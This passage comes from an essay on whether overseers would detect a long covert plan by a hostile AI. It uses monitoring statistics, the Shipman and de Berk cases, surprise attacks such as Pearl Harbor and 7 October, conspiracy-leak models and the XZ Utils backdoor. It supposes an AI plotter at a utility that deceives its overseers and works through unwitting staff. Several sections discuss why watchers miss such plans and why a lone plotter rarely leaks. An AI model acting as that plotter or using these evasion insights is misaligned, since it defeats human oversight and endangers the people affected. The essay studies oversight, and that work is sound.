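The last two rows assume that one in 100,000 superintelligent AIs is a plotter, but nobody knows the real base rate. A colleague who believes that one in ten would be hostile needs a total of only 6.8 to be 99% sure, which takes him about 54 weeks with a shift of 0.5. Starting from one in 100,000, she needs 129 weeks, by which time the two-year installation is over. For nearly a year and a half, they could look at the same scores, make no mistakes, and still disagree about whether to stop the project. Much of the public argument about AI risk probably also comes from different starting estimates, and more evidence of the same weak kind would settle it only slowly.

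### Missing what is rarely there

All of this assumes that the observer weighs each clue correctly, but people tend to overlook rare things even when they are searching for them. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers searched pictures somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained a target, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

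The volunteers may often have seen the target. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff asked 20 people to look for a tool among toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to take back their previous answer. When only 2% of the pictures contained a tool, people without that key missed 31% of the tools, while people with it missed 10%. They had got so used to answering "no tool" that they gave it before they could stop themselves. This is encouraging for anyone who reviews an AI's work at her own pace and can go back to it, but less so for someone who approves hundreds of routine requests a day.

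In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined the results of 29 publications. They found that when targets are rare, people become much more willing to answer that no target is present, but they don't reliably get worse at telling targets from other things. The shift in willingness was larger in experiments where people learned after every picture whether they had been right. Few people who watch for rare targets outside the laboratory get such feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the shift. Smaller studies also reported larger effects, which may mean that some weaker results were never published.

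Part of this reluctance is sensible. If targets are rare, an ambiguous shape is more likely to be harmless, and a good observer should want more evidence before she raises an alarm. But she will then miss more real targets. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players knew what all the illegal items looked like, an advantage that someone watching for a hostile AI plan may not have. They still spotted only 27% of the illegal items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, compared with 92% of those that appeared more than 1% of the time.

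### A doctor whose patients died naturally

In January 1986 an 81-year-old woman with a bad chest was expecting a visit from her doctor. When her great-grandchildren called at tea-time, nobody answered the door. Their aunt looked through the window and saw her dead on the sofa. Nothing about the death seemed suspicious. Sixteen years later a public inquiry concluded that the doctor, Harold Shipman, had almost certainly killed her with an injection of diamorphine, the medical form of heroin. In *Shipman's statistical legacy*, Spiegelhalter and Best (2004) tell her story under a changed name.

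Between 1975 and 1998, Shipman, a mild-mannered family doctor near Manchester, murdered at least 215 people, and the inquiry suspected him of 45 more murders. Spiegelhalter's *The Art of Statistics* describes how he visited elderly patients after lunch, when they were usually alone, and offered them an injection to make them more comfortable. Afterwards he altered their medical records to make the deaths look natural and expected. A single post-mortem would have exposed him, but nobody ordered one because the patients were old and appeared to have died of natural causes.

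He gave himself away by forging a victim's will in his own favour, which made her daughter, a solicitor, suspicious. Investigators then discovered that his computer had recorded the time of every change he made to the records, and found lethal levels of diamorphine in 15 exhumed bodies. Once statisticians plotted his patients' times of death, it was obvious that they had died overwhelmingly in the early afternoon, unlike the patients of other local doctors. The times had been on the death certificates for years, but nobody had had a reason to plot them.

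In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a version of Wald's test to deaths among Harold Shipman's patients aged 65 and over, using data from 1979 to 1997. The test could have raised an alarm in 1985 or in 1997, depending on where the data came from and whose death rate they compared with his. These choices can shift the alarm by twelve years, and an observer has to make them before she knows what she will find. Someone monitoring AI systems also needs a baseline of honest behavior, and may not have one if every system available for comparison is a copy of the same model.

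The earlier alarm would have come at the end of 1985, just before the woman with the bad chest died. She was the 65th of the 260 confirmed and probable victims. Even this almost ideal detector would have been too late for 64 people, though it could have led to his arrest in time to save nearly 200. Spiegelhalter and Best point out that the detector was theoretical, because nobody had the death rates of individual family doctors.

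Plus Magazine's *Could maths have caught Shipman* gives figures that fit the weekly example above. In the early 1990s, about ten more of Shipman's patients were dying each year than expected, a shift of 1.7 standard deviations. This gives about 1.4 units of information a year, so reaching a threshold of 9.2 would take a little over six years and more than 60 excess deaths. By 1998 there were nearly 40 excess deaths a year and the shift was 6.6, enough for a single annual figure to cross the threshold. Shipman became easy to detect only once he was killing much faster, and a more patient murderer might never have sped up.

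All of this treats Shipman as the only doctor under observation. England and Wales had at least 27,000 family doctors, and a health service that didn't know which one to suspect would have had to test them all. With a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 doctors, chance alone would have led it to suspect about three innocent ones. Doctors' death rates also differ for reasons other than chance and murder. Researchers at Imperial College London found that the rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjusting for patients' ages.

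They tested a monitoring system on 1,009 doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve crossed the alarm threshold, including Shipman. The other eleven had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained why they crossed it. At the same rate, about 320 doctors would be flagged across England and Wales. *Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) reports results for the same doctors with a more sensitive setting, designed to catch 97% of those whose patients' mortality had risen markedly. It flagged 33, again including Shipman, which would mean about 880 across the two countries.

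A witness statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a British inquiry into the care of babies at a Chester hospital, estimates that the system would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. It adds that the alarm alone would not have shown that he was a murderer. Spiegelhalter and Best likewise see such alarms as a screening tool for deciding when to start a careful investigation in several stages.

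Investigators who suspect a doctor of murder can quickly learn more by ordering a post-mortem, which gives more evidence than years of death statistics. They don't need to be 99% sure before ordering one. The two-person rule for keys could give the engineer at the utility a similar test, which would put her in a much better position. Without one, she has to keep adding up small clues.

### A nurse and a run of deaths

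The case of the Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk shows the danger of seeing a plan too readily. In September 2001 a baby died at a children's hospital in The Hague. The doctors at first considered the death natural. Then colleagues remarked on how often de Berk had been present when patients died or needed resuscitation, and the hospital went to the police. Investigators searched her past shifts for more suspicious incidents and found them. In 2003 a court sentenced her to life imprisonment for four murders and three attempted murders. The following year an appeal court raised the number of murders to seven.

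An expert had told the first court that the probability of so many incidents coinciding with one nurse's shifts by chance was one in 342 million. The calculation used a biased list of incidents, because staff had searched hardest for them on de Berk's shifts and often knew she had been there when they judged whether an event was suspicious. Seven patients had died on the ward in the three years before she joined it, and six died during her three years there.

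The expert had also calculated a probability for each of three wards and multiplied the results. With this method, each additional ward can only make the product smaller. A nurse who had worked on twenty wards, with an ordinary result of 1 in 2 on each, would end up with about 1 in a million. In Wald's test, by contrast, an ordinary result lowers the total evidence against the nurse. When statisticians later corrected the data and allowed for normal differences between nurses, they arrived at a chance of about 1 in 25.

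Even if the figure of 1 in 342 million had been correct, it would not have been the probability that she was innocent. To estimate that probability, the court would also have had to consider how rarely nurses murder their patients and how likely the same pattern would be if she had murdered hers.

The appeal court said that it did not rely on the statistics. It reasoned that once some of the murders had been proven, weaker evidence was enough for the others. This reasoning is sound in itself, since a nurse who has poisoned one patient is much more likely to have poisoned another. But it made the whole case depend on the evidence for the first few alleged murders. When experts re-examined the baby's death, they found no good evidence of poisoning, and the remaining deaths no longer looked suspicious, since those patients had been seriously ill. A court acquitted de Berk in 2010, after she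 had spent more than six years in custody.

The researchers who flagged Shipman and eleven other doctors avoided this mistake by looking for innocent explanations before accusing anyone. They were working with old records and could take as long as they liked. But each week the engineer at the utility spends checking leaves less time to act before it is too late.

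## Why were armies surprised by attacks they had been warned of?

Military intelligence officers have advantages over the engineer at the utility. They know who their enemies are, have large staffs to watch them, and already accept that enemies sometimes attack. Yet armies have repeatedly suffered *strategic surprise*, a consequential attack that the victim failed to anticipate, often despite having been warned. Arnold's *Non-State-Led Strategic Surprise and U.S. Foreign Policy* quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who defines it as a case where the victim "does not appreciate whether, when, where, or how the adversary will strike". An army that fully expects a war can therefore still be surprised by when or where it starts.

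### Pearl Harbor, 1941

By late November 1941, American leaders expected war with Japan at any moment. On November 27, Washington warned Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii, that Japan would probably make an aggressive move within days. The message named the Philippines, the Kra Peninsula in Southeast Asia and Borneo as likely targets. General Walter Short, whose troops had the job of protecting the fleet, received a similar warning that named no targets. Ten days later, planes from Japanese aircraft carriers attacked Pearl Harbor, and more than 2,400 Americans died.

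The defenders of Pearl Harbor had considered the possibility of an air attack. *Advancement of Rear Admiral Kimmel and Major General Short* (Dorn, 1995), a Pentagon review of the two men's conduct, recounts that the US Navy had practised air strikes on Pearl Harbor in the 1930s. Early in 1941, the Secretary of the Navy ranked air bombing first among the dangers to the fleet there. In March, two officers in Hawaii warned that a fast Japanese raiding force might arrive without any warning from American intelligence. The real attack was larger and more complex than anyone had envisioned, but the defenders probably had the background knowledge to understand such a plan.

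Much of the evidence was in Washington, where codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages. On 24 September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report the positions of ships in the harbour on a grid. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, top officers in Washington read the message without much interest, and nobody passed it to Kimmel or Short. The request did not stand out, because Japanese officials had a reputation for collecting as much information as they could. *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), the Central Intelligence Group's digest of the congressional inquiry, cites testimony that the Japanese were also investigating naval installations in Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila.

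Kimmel had evidence of his own. On 1 December, the Japanese navy changed its radio call signs after one month instead of the usual six. The next day, his intelligence officer reported having no reliable information on four of Japan's carriers, which had sent no radio messages for at least two weeks. Kimmel accepted an estimate that they were probably in home waters. On 3 December, he learned that Japanese embassies and consulates were destroying their codes. He did not consider this vitally important and did not tell Short, who later testified that no other information would have affected him more. One of Short's own intelligence officers had heard about the codes from naval sources, but it remains unclear whether Short himself had heard.

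On the evening of 6 December, an assistant showed Short the transcript of a telephone call between Honolulu and Japan. The caller in Japan had asked about aircraft, searchlights and ships, and the two speakers had also talked about flowers, possibly in code. Short and his intelligence chief replied that the assistant was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

Short had put his forces on alert against sabotage. He wrongly assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, and Kimmel wrongly assumed that the army had its radar, guns and fighters ready. At 7:02 the next morning, two soldiers at a radar station saw a large group of aircraft approaching. The officer on duty told them the aircraft were American bombers arriving from the mainland (Copple, 2024, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*). The attack began within the hour, and the commanders learned only then that Hawaii was a target.

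Even if the duty officer had guessed right, most of Short's defences would not have been ready. His fighters were on four hours' notice, and most of his antiaircraft batteries needed more than two hours. The last moment when a warning can help depends on the defender's readiness as well as the attacker's plan. For the fighters, that moment was about four in the morning, three hours before anyone saw the planes. Dorn thinks the Americans probably could not have prevented the attack, although a better state of alert would have reduced their losses.

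### The Yom Kippur War, 1973

On 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, which Israel had captured in 1967. Israel's defence depended on reservists, whom the army planned to call up at least two days before a war. The Director of Military Intelligence, Eli Zeira, had promised enough warning to do so. The official inquiry, the Agranat Commission (1974), found that he had no grounds for such an absolute promise.

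Israeli intelligence relied on a theory that officers called "the conception". It held that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. The Egyptians agreed that their air force was too weak for this, but they decided to attack anyway by sending ground forces across the Suez Canal, protected by dense antiaircraft missiles. In plan-recognition terms, the Israeli analysts had only one Egyptian war plan in their library, and the actions they saw did not match it.

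In 1973, Israel saw Egypt and Syria mass forces of unprecedented size on its borders, and its military intelligence received numerous warning reports. According to the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013), the Americans also had a report by 29 September of a Syrian plan to attack the Golan Heights with at least four divisions along an 80-kilometre front. Another report described troop movements as war preparations under the guise of training.

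But Israeli intelligence took the Syrian deployment to be defensive and the Egyptian one to be an exercise. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, partly to accustom the Israelis to them. Its president, Anwar Sadat, had also threatened war several times in the previous two years without starting one.

Israel probably had until 4 October to begin an orderly call-up of its reserves. On that day, Egypt appeared to be sending reservists home, and an American intelligence memorandum called major hostilities unlikely. The Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War* reports that an intern at the US National Security Agency, who had believed since September that war was imminent, briefed the CIA and met with scepticism. The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War* cites testimony to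 the commission that at least 93% of Egypt's officers did not know they were about to go to war. An Israeli spy who befriended one of them would very likely have been told, in good faith, that the preparations were an exercise.

Zeira's staff began to lose confidence on the morning of 5 October but continued to call the probability of war "low" or even "lower than low". At about 4:30 a.m. on the 6th, after new intelligence, Zeira announced that war would break out at six that evening. It began at two in the afternoon, which gave the army nine and a half hours of warning instead of the 48 or more it had planned on.

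Zeira could have sought better evidence from Israel's listening devices in Egypt. In the last week before the war, Colonel Menachem Digli asked him several times a day to switch them on. Zeira refused each time, according to testimony in The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures*. The commission concluded that his faith in the conception had made him too cautious about using the means available to him. Like the officials who saw no need for a post-mortem on Harold Shipman's patients, he skipped a strong test because he already had an innocent explanation.

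In May, five months before the war, American analysts wrote that if Egypt went to war, it would do so in spite of the military consequences, to force the great powers to intervene. Yet on the day the war started, an American intelligence document still described an attack by Syria as suicidal. The analysts had come close to the correct motive in May but did not believe that it was now at work.

### The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023

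In late 2023, Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in the *New York Times* that Israel had obtained Hamas's plan, a document of about 40 pages, more than a year before the group attacked from the Gaza Strip. The document, which Israeli officials code-named "Jericho Wall", described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out cameras and automatic guns along the border, and gunmen crossing in large numbers by paraglider, on motorcycles and on foot. The gunmen were to overrun towns and army bases, including a divisional headquarters. On 7 October 2023, Hamas did these things and killed about 1,200 people.

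The document circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, and they understood it. They dismissed it as "aspirational", as Copple notes, because they thought an operation on this scale was beyond Hamas. It also gave no date. Soon after obtaining it, the army's Gaza division concluded that it could not yet determine whether Hamas had fully adopted the plan. That was a fair assessment at the time, because armed groups and armies write many plans that they never carry out, so a document alone can't show that somebody has decided to use it.

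In July 2023, Israel received evidence that Hamas was preparing to use its Jericho Wall attack plan. An experienced analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, observed a day-long Hamas exercise and reported that it matched the plan. A colonel in the Gaza division praised her work but called the scenario "totally imaginative". She replied that the plan was designed to start a war, not just to raid a village. The colonel advised waiting patiently. This was about three months before the attack, so the army still had ample time to reinforce the border.

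The Israeli army's own inquiries, published in February 2025, found that commanders had believed Hamas was more interested in governing Gaza than in fighting a war. Planners' worst case was an invasion at up to eight points along the border, but Hamas used more than 60 routes. Intelligence that the army assessed after the attack also indicated that Hamas had nearly launched it three times before. An officer who predicted each time that nothing would happen would have been right, even though the plan was real.

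The night before Hamas attacked, Israeli intelligence noticed that dozens of the group's members had switched their phones to Israeli SIM cards. They had done this before without attacking. Senior officers discussed the signs in the early hours, judged that an attack was not imminent and planned to discuss them again in the morning. The attack began at about half past six. The former Israeli intelligence officer Shmuel Bar points out that it was a Jewish holiday and the army had thinned out its forces on the border.

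In *Intelligence and the "Unknown Unknown"*, Bar (2025) distinguishes between surprises from a known threat that seemed unlikely in the circumstances and surprises that nobody had considered possible. He puts Pearl Harbor and the Yom Kippur War in the first group. He argues that the 2023 attack also belongs there, although it felt unimaginable, and Jericho Wall is strong evidence for his view.

### Noise, fixed ideas, deception and dismissal

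The historian Roberta Wohlstetter gave the classic explanation of the surprise at Pearl Harbor in 1962. She distinguished *signals*, evidence that bears on the enemy's plan, from the noise around them. According to the publisher's account of her book *Pearl Harbor*, the evidence was spread across several government agencies, and some of it was lost among signs that pointed to a Japanese advance southward or into Siberia. Secrecy rules kept other evidence from people who could have used it.

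This explanation fits Pearl Harbor well. The signals that pointed south were accurate, because Japan also attacked the Philippines and other targets that day. An analyst who followed them would have expected the war but not the attack on Hawaii. Noise explains the other two cases less well. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, observes that later studies of surprise attacks, including the 1973 attack, found reliable warnings that people had misinterpreted. In 2023, nobody had to sift through contradictory reports to learn what an attack would look like, because Jericho Wall described one. There was still plenty of noise about when it would come, since exercises and SIM card activity had so often not been followed by an attack.

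Other scholars put more weight on what analysts already believe. In Arnold's summary, Michael Handel described three barriers that a warning must pass: the enemy, the international environment and the noise that analysts create through their own assumptions. Ephraim Kam's *Surprise Attack* (1988) also stressed how existing beliefs shape the way analysts interpret new information. Israel's "conception" of 1973 is the standard example, and the belief that Hamas preferred governing to war is another. Keinon reports in *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning* that an Israeli intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning that Syria would attack.

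This explanation fits almost any surprise, because after every unexpected attack investigators can find a mistaken belief that people held too long and call it rigid. The conception had a good record until October 1973. In May, the Israeli command had thought war more likely than it would in October, and no war came. *Analysis, War, and Decision* (Betts, 1978) reports that the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility as a result and could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. Without some theory of what Egypt wanted, an analyst could not have interpreted the troop movements. To show that a belief was unreasonably rigid, a critic needs evidence that people refused to test it, such as Zeira's refusal to switch on the listening devices.

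Barton Whaley thought that scholars had underrated deception. He studied the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and argued that the Germans had misled Stalin by making the evidence less ambiguous, so that it pointed clearly to the wrong conclusion. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, contrasts this account with Wohlstetter's.

A successfully deceived watcher should be confident, while one lost in noise should be unsure, so the "lower than low" estimate favours Whaley's account of 1973. Egypt and Syria did deceive on a large scale. Besides holding the annual exercises, they planted newspaper stories about neglected equipment and placed Syrian tanks in defensive positions. Deception mattered less at Pearl Harbor. The Japanese navy sent false radio traffic to hide its carriers' departure, but Kimmel's staff knew they had lost track of the carriers. Before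 its attack, Hamas stayed out of fighting between Israel and another armed group in Gaza, which helped it seem uninterested in war.

But deception and fixed ideas are hard to separate. The Egyptians could disguise an invasion as an exercise because the Israelis already believed that Egypt was not ready for war. If the Israelis had been less confident, they might have used the week of the exercise to mobilise.

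Betts blamed leaders more than analysts. He argued that authorities often hear correct estimates and dismiss them, so better analysis alone cannot prevent surprise. Borer, Twining and Burkett make a similar case about the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. According to Copple's summary, American intelligence clearly warned of all three, but presidents and defence officials did not widely recognize the warnings, which contradicted the policies they were pursuing.

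The three attacks support this only in part. In 1973, the official estimate that reached the Israeli cabinet was wrong, so ministers who trusted it were not dismissing a correct one. The commission cleared the prime minister, Golda Meir, and the defence minister of personal responsibility. Critics think it was too lenient. One such critique, the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War*, points out that King Hussein of Jordan had warned Meir in person on 25 September. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph puts more of the blame on Zeira, who he argues misled the political leadership, according to a review of his book in INSS's *Sudden attack* (2022).

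Officers at lower levels often dismissed concerns. Short dismissed his assistant's concerns, Zeira dismissed Digli's, and the colonel dismissed the analyst's. In each case, someone had noticed something worrying but needed the agreement of a superior who had an ordinary explanation for it.

A rule that superiors should always listen to such people would not solve the problem. Betts notes that in 1973 officials disregarded raw warning signs because the signs contradicted the finished analysis. In the Cyprus crisis a year later, they made the opposite mistake, relying on the latest raw reports instead of the analysis. He also retells a story about a British official who worked in the Foreign Office's research department from 1903 to 1950. Every year, worried colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and every year he denied them, which he said was wrong only twice.

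One official who dismissed the warnings of war every year was right about 96% of the time, but he missed both world wars. An official who accepted every warning would have been wrong nearly every year. The same problem arises in detecting plots, because real ones are rare and false alarms are frequent. Neither official could have avoided it by being more open-minded.

A warning that works can also look false, because if the attacker sees that the defender is ready and calls off the attack, the people who predicted it seem mistaken. This may have happened in May 1973, when, according to the CIA's history, negotiations seemed to have averted an Egyptian attack. Elazar may have lost his credibility over an alarm that was partly justified.

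### Were the signs as clear as they look now?

Investigators knew the outcome of each of these attacks before they opened the files. Wohlstetter wrote that relevant signals are much easier to sort from irrelevant ones after the event, when everyone can see what disaster they signalled. This reflects what psychologists call *hindsight bias*, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once we know that it happened.

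In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), Baruch Fischhoff measured how knowing an outcome affects people's judgment of how likely it had been. He gave volunteers a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked them to estimate the probability of each of four outcomes. Volunteers who did not know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance on average. Those told that the British had won gave it 57%. He told others, falsely, that the Gurkhas had won, and they gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those told no result. Being told a result also changed which facts in the account volunteers considered relevant. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they still gave it too high a probability.

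In 2004, Guilbault and colleagues combined 95 studies of hindsight bias. The average effect was 0.39 standard deviations, enough to move a typical estimate to about the 65th percentile of estimates made by people who don't know the outcome. This effect is modest, but an individual reviewing a disaster may be affected much more.

The request for ship positions at Pearl Harbor, now often called the "bomb plot message", looks clearer in hindsight than it was at the time. When Tokyo sent it in September, Japan's naval leadership had not adopted the plan to attack Pearl Harbor. Arnold notes that the General Staff resisted the plan until October, so until then nobody in Washington could have known that Japan would carry it out. Japanese officers also did not list the consulate's harbour reports among the information that the attacking force had used. The congressional committee concluded that the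 messages did not amount to a bomb plot, although it thought that Washington should have sent them to Hawaii. Shlaim similarly argues that the Agranat Commission dwelt on the signals that had pointed to the attack and paid too little attention to the many contrary signs.

Hindsight bias casts much less doubt on statements that people wrote down beforehand, and the intern's briefing, the reprimand and the analyst's emails all predate the attacks they concerned. But investigators search harder for people who turned out to be right than for people who predicted wars that did not happen, just as Lucia de Berk's hospital searched harder for incidents on her shifts than on other nurses' shifts. The analyst in Unit 8200 impresses us partly because Hamas attacked. To judge how much weight her warning deserved, we would need to know how many equally confident warnings were not followed by an attack.

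This objection is serious for anyone who blames Kimmel or Zeira. If the signs were less clear than they now appear, the officers faced a harder task than their critics suppose, and understanding the attack afterwards is an even poorer guide to whether they could have recognized it beforehand.

### Attacks that the defenders saw coming

Scholars have written far more about disasters than about attacks that were stopped, so the literature may exaggerate how often warning fails. In the best-known recent success, the United States and Britain warned of Russia's February 2022 invasion of Ukraine about three months ahead. Russia spoke openly of its claims on Ukraine, moved troops towards the border, and set up field hospitals nearby shortly before the attack.

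A field hospital is better evidence of a coming attack than another column of tanks, because an army on exercise has less need of a hospital. In the previous section's terms, it has a higher likelihood ratio. Japan's destruction of its codes in 1941 was similar evidence, as was the departure of Soviet families from Egypt and Syria just before the 1973 war. An exercise could explain the troops at the border, but not why an ally would fly out its children. *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*, in The Jerusalem Post, reports that the commission faulted Zeira for failing to disclose fully what he knew about those families.

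The Americans also had intelligence about Russia's intentions and war plans, not just its troops. But Israel had Hamas's attack plan before the 2023 attack, so having the plan cannot fully explain why Israel was surprised and the Americans were not. American leaders in 2022 believed that Russia might carry out its plan, and over several months they could watch its preparations match the plan.

France and Germany saw the build-up too, but the invasion still surprised them. Copple attributes this to their refusal to believe that Vladimir Putin was serious. The head of the French armed forces, Thierry Burkhard, said afterwards that his country's services had expected the cost of conquering Ukraine to deter Russia. American analysts had reasoned similarly about Sadat in 1973. The French were right that the war would be enormously costly, and many American officials were wrong to expect Kyiv to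 fall within days. Analysts who correctly expect an attack to go badly can therefore wrongly conclude that it won't happen.

False alarms also did more harm to some governments than to others. A mistaken public warning would have caused the United States some embarrassment. In Ukraine, the president complained in January 2022 that talk of imminent war was causing panic and harming the economy. This difference may help to explain why the Americans were more willing to issue warnings, although they also had better intelligence.

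Erik Dahl, a former US naval intelligence officer, has tried to correct the bias towards failures by also studying successes. His *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) argues that general warnings are fairly easy to produce but seldom lead to action. Defenders need precise warning of a particular attack, and leaders willing to believe it. The Americans had neither at Pearl Harbor. Six months later, codebreakers worked out that the Japanese fleet was heading for Midway, another American base in the Pacific, and roughly when it would arrive. Admiral Chester Nimitz, Kimmel's successor, trusted them and laid an ambush that sank four Japanese carriers.

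Dahl also examined 176 failed terrorist plots against American targets. Most failed because of ordinary police work, informants and tips from the public, rather than analysts piecing together scattered clues. The plots that police stop may be the clumsier ones, so these results can't show that informants would expose a careful plotter. They do suggest that a defender gains more from an insider who reports on a plan than from better analysis of the same outside signs. But insiders can only report plans they know about, and in October 1973 most Egyptian officers did not know that their army was about to attack.

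Waiting for such precise warning is also risky. The economist Thomas Schelling, in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, wrote that people fail to rise to the occasion "until they are sure it is the occasion", by which time it is usually too late (reproduced in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018). Copple therefore advises military planners to base their plans on ambiguous warnings and not count on clear ones. Similarly, the Agranat Commission thought the evidence had justified a partial call-up of Israel's reserves a week before the war, when the enemy's intentions were still uncertain.

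### What the three attacks establish

Scholars chose these cases because the defenders failed, so the cases cannot show how often defenders fail. They can still test the unstated premise that humans would notice in time any plan they could understand, because one clear exception refutes a general rule. Jericho Wall is an unusually clear exception. Israeli officers had read the plan in detail more than a year before Hamas carried it out, and the attack still surprised them.

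Israeli officers had not learned from Hamas's plan whether the group could carry it out, whether its leaders had decided to, or when they would attack. Each question required separate evidence, which Hamas had good reason to hide. The analyst in Unit 8200 came closest. While the army could still have acted, she concluded from a Hamas exercise that the plan was a serious preparation for war. But everything she could show the colonel was also consistent with a group rehearsing an attack it only hoped to make.

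## Do long covert plans give themselves away?

Hamas kept its decision to attack hidden for months. The plan at the utility takes about two years, and an AI with larger aims might need longer. Many people doubt, with good reason, that anyone could keep up a deception for so long.

A plotter must avoid every mistake, because a watcher needs to catch only one. If each step carries a 1% chance of a visible slip, a plan with 200 steps has only a 13% chance of avoiding them all. Slips also stay on file, so a log entry that puzzled nobody in March can still expose the plot in November, when someone has a reason to reread it. If the plot has many members, one of them may talk, out of guilt, for money or by accident. An AI that wants to overpower people also has to get hold of computers, electricity, money or human helpers, and it can't hide all of this, because somebody will see the invoices. If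 all this is right, the engineer at the utility doesn't have to deduce the plan from its early steps, because sooner or later the AI will do something that gives it away.

### How long can a group keep a secret?

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly members talk. He wanted to show that a hoax as large as a faked moon landing would have come out long ago. In his model, a leak by any member exposes the whole plot, and members leak independently of one another. The probability that a plot with N members has come out after t years is

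L = 1 − exp(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is the chance that a given member leaks in a given year, and φ is the chance that at least one of them does.

To estimate p, Grimes used three real scandals: the internet surveillance that Edward Snowden revealed at the US National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each scandal broke. The surveillance lasted about six years at an agency of 30,000 people, which gives a p of about 4 in a million. The FBI case involved about 500 people and gives a p 60 times higher.

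Grimes used the lowest leak rate, to be generous to conspirators. At that rate, a plot with 1,257 members has about a 0.51% chance of being exposed each year and a 5% chance over ten years. At the FBI rate, a plot with only 21 members would run the same risk.

The paper contained a mathematical error. For groups that shrink as members die, its curves implied that the chance a plot had already been exposed could fall over time. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016), a reader, nmrqip, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed the equations, and the results for groups of constant size stand. But the formula still gives odd results for very large groups. Because φ can never exceed 1, a plot with a billion members would have a 37% chance of staying secret through its first year.

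*Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen, 2022) makes more serious objections. Grimes used only plots that had come out, and nobody knows how many never did. He concedes that this may make p too high, but thinks his cautious choices elsewhere outweigh it. Grimes also counted everyone who worked at the NSA, although far fewer people knew about the surveillance. If only 300 of them knew, each was about 100 times more likely to talk than he calculated. These two errors push p in opposite directions, and we can't tell which is larger.

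Hagen also disputes that one leak is enough. An AT&T technician, Mark Klein, alleged in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data, and the NSA employees Thomas Drake and Bill Binney revealed more. Little changed until Snowden supplied proof in 2013. At Tuskegee, Peter Buxtun tried repeatedly to expose the study before he succeeded. Other critics sent an editorial about it to two leading newspapers and got no response. A leak, like any other warning, therefore has to be believed, and an informer can meet the same disbelief as the Israeli analyst who warned about Hamas.

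Many plots also need secrecy only for a while. The AI at the utility needs it until the update goes live, and then announces itself. More importantly, the AI is the plot's only member, since the purchasing staff, the contractor and the data centre manager all help without knowing it. With Grimes's lowest p, a lone conspirator has about a 1 in 120,000 chance of giving himself away within two years. That number isn't reliable for an AI, because Grimes estimated p from human scandals. But a plotter who works through unwitting helpers is much less likely to be exposed by a leak than one who needs a thousand accomplices.

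### A slow login

A lone plotter can still slip. In 2024, a single anomaly exposed an attack on XZ Utils, a free data-compression program that many Linux systems use. Lasse Collin maintained the program alone and unpaid. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years becoming a trusted contributor, then planted a backdoor, a hidden way into other people's computers.

- Late 2021: Jia Tan appeared, according to the chronology in Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). An account in that name made a change to a different project that seemed to concern an error message but also made the code less safe, as TechTarget reports. The change looks suspicious in retrospect, but according to an account that Schneier, in *XZ Utils Backdoor*, reproduces, no one noticed at the time.
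- 2022: Tan offered an improvement to XZ Utils. Almost immediately a stranger named Jigar Kumar joined the discussion and began to complain about Collin's work as maintainer. Anyone reading the exchange would have seen a helpful volunteer and an impatient user.
- 2022 to 2024: Tan kept contributing, and developers came to trust the account. It gained the right to approve changes and publish new versions.
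- Early 2024: Tan published two versions that contained the backdoor. Some test versions of Linux adopted them, as did one regular version that takes updates continuously, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.
- March 2024: Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on databases, noticed that logging in to a test machine used too much processing power. It also took too long, as Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* recounts. He traced the problem to XZ Utils.
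- 29 March 2024: Freund published his findings. Developers quickly removed the code, and within three days Cox had put together a detailed history of the whole campaign.

Within days of Freund's report, other people understood a plan that had been running for well over two years. He also recognized it in time, since LWN's early assessment was that nobody had yet used the backdoor. The case supports the optimists, because one slip was enough to expose the plan even though the attacker had been patient and careful.

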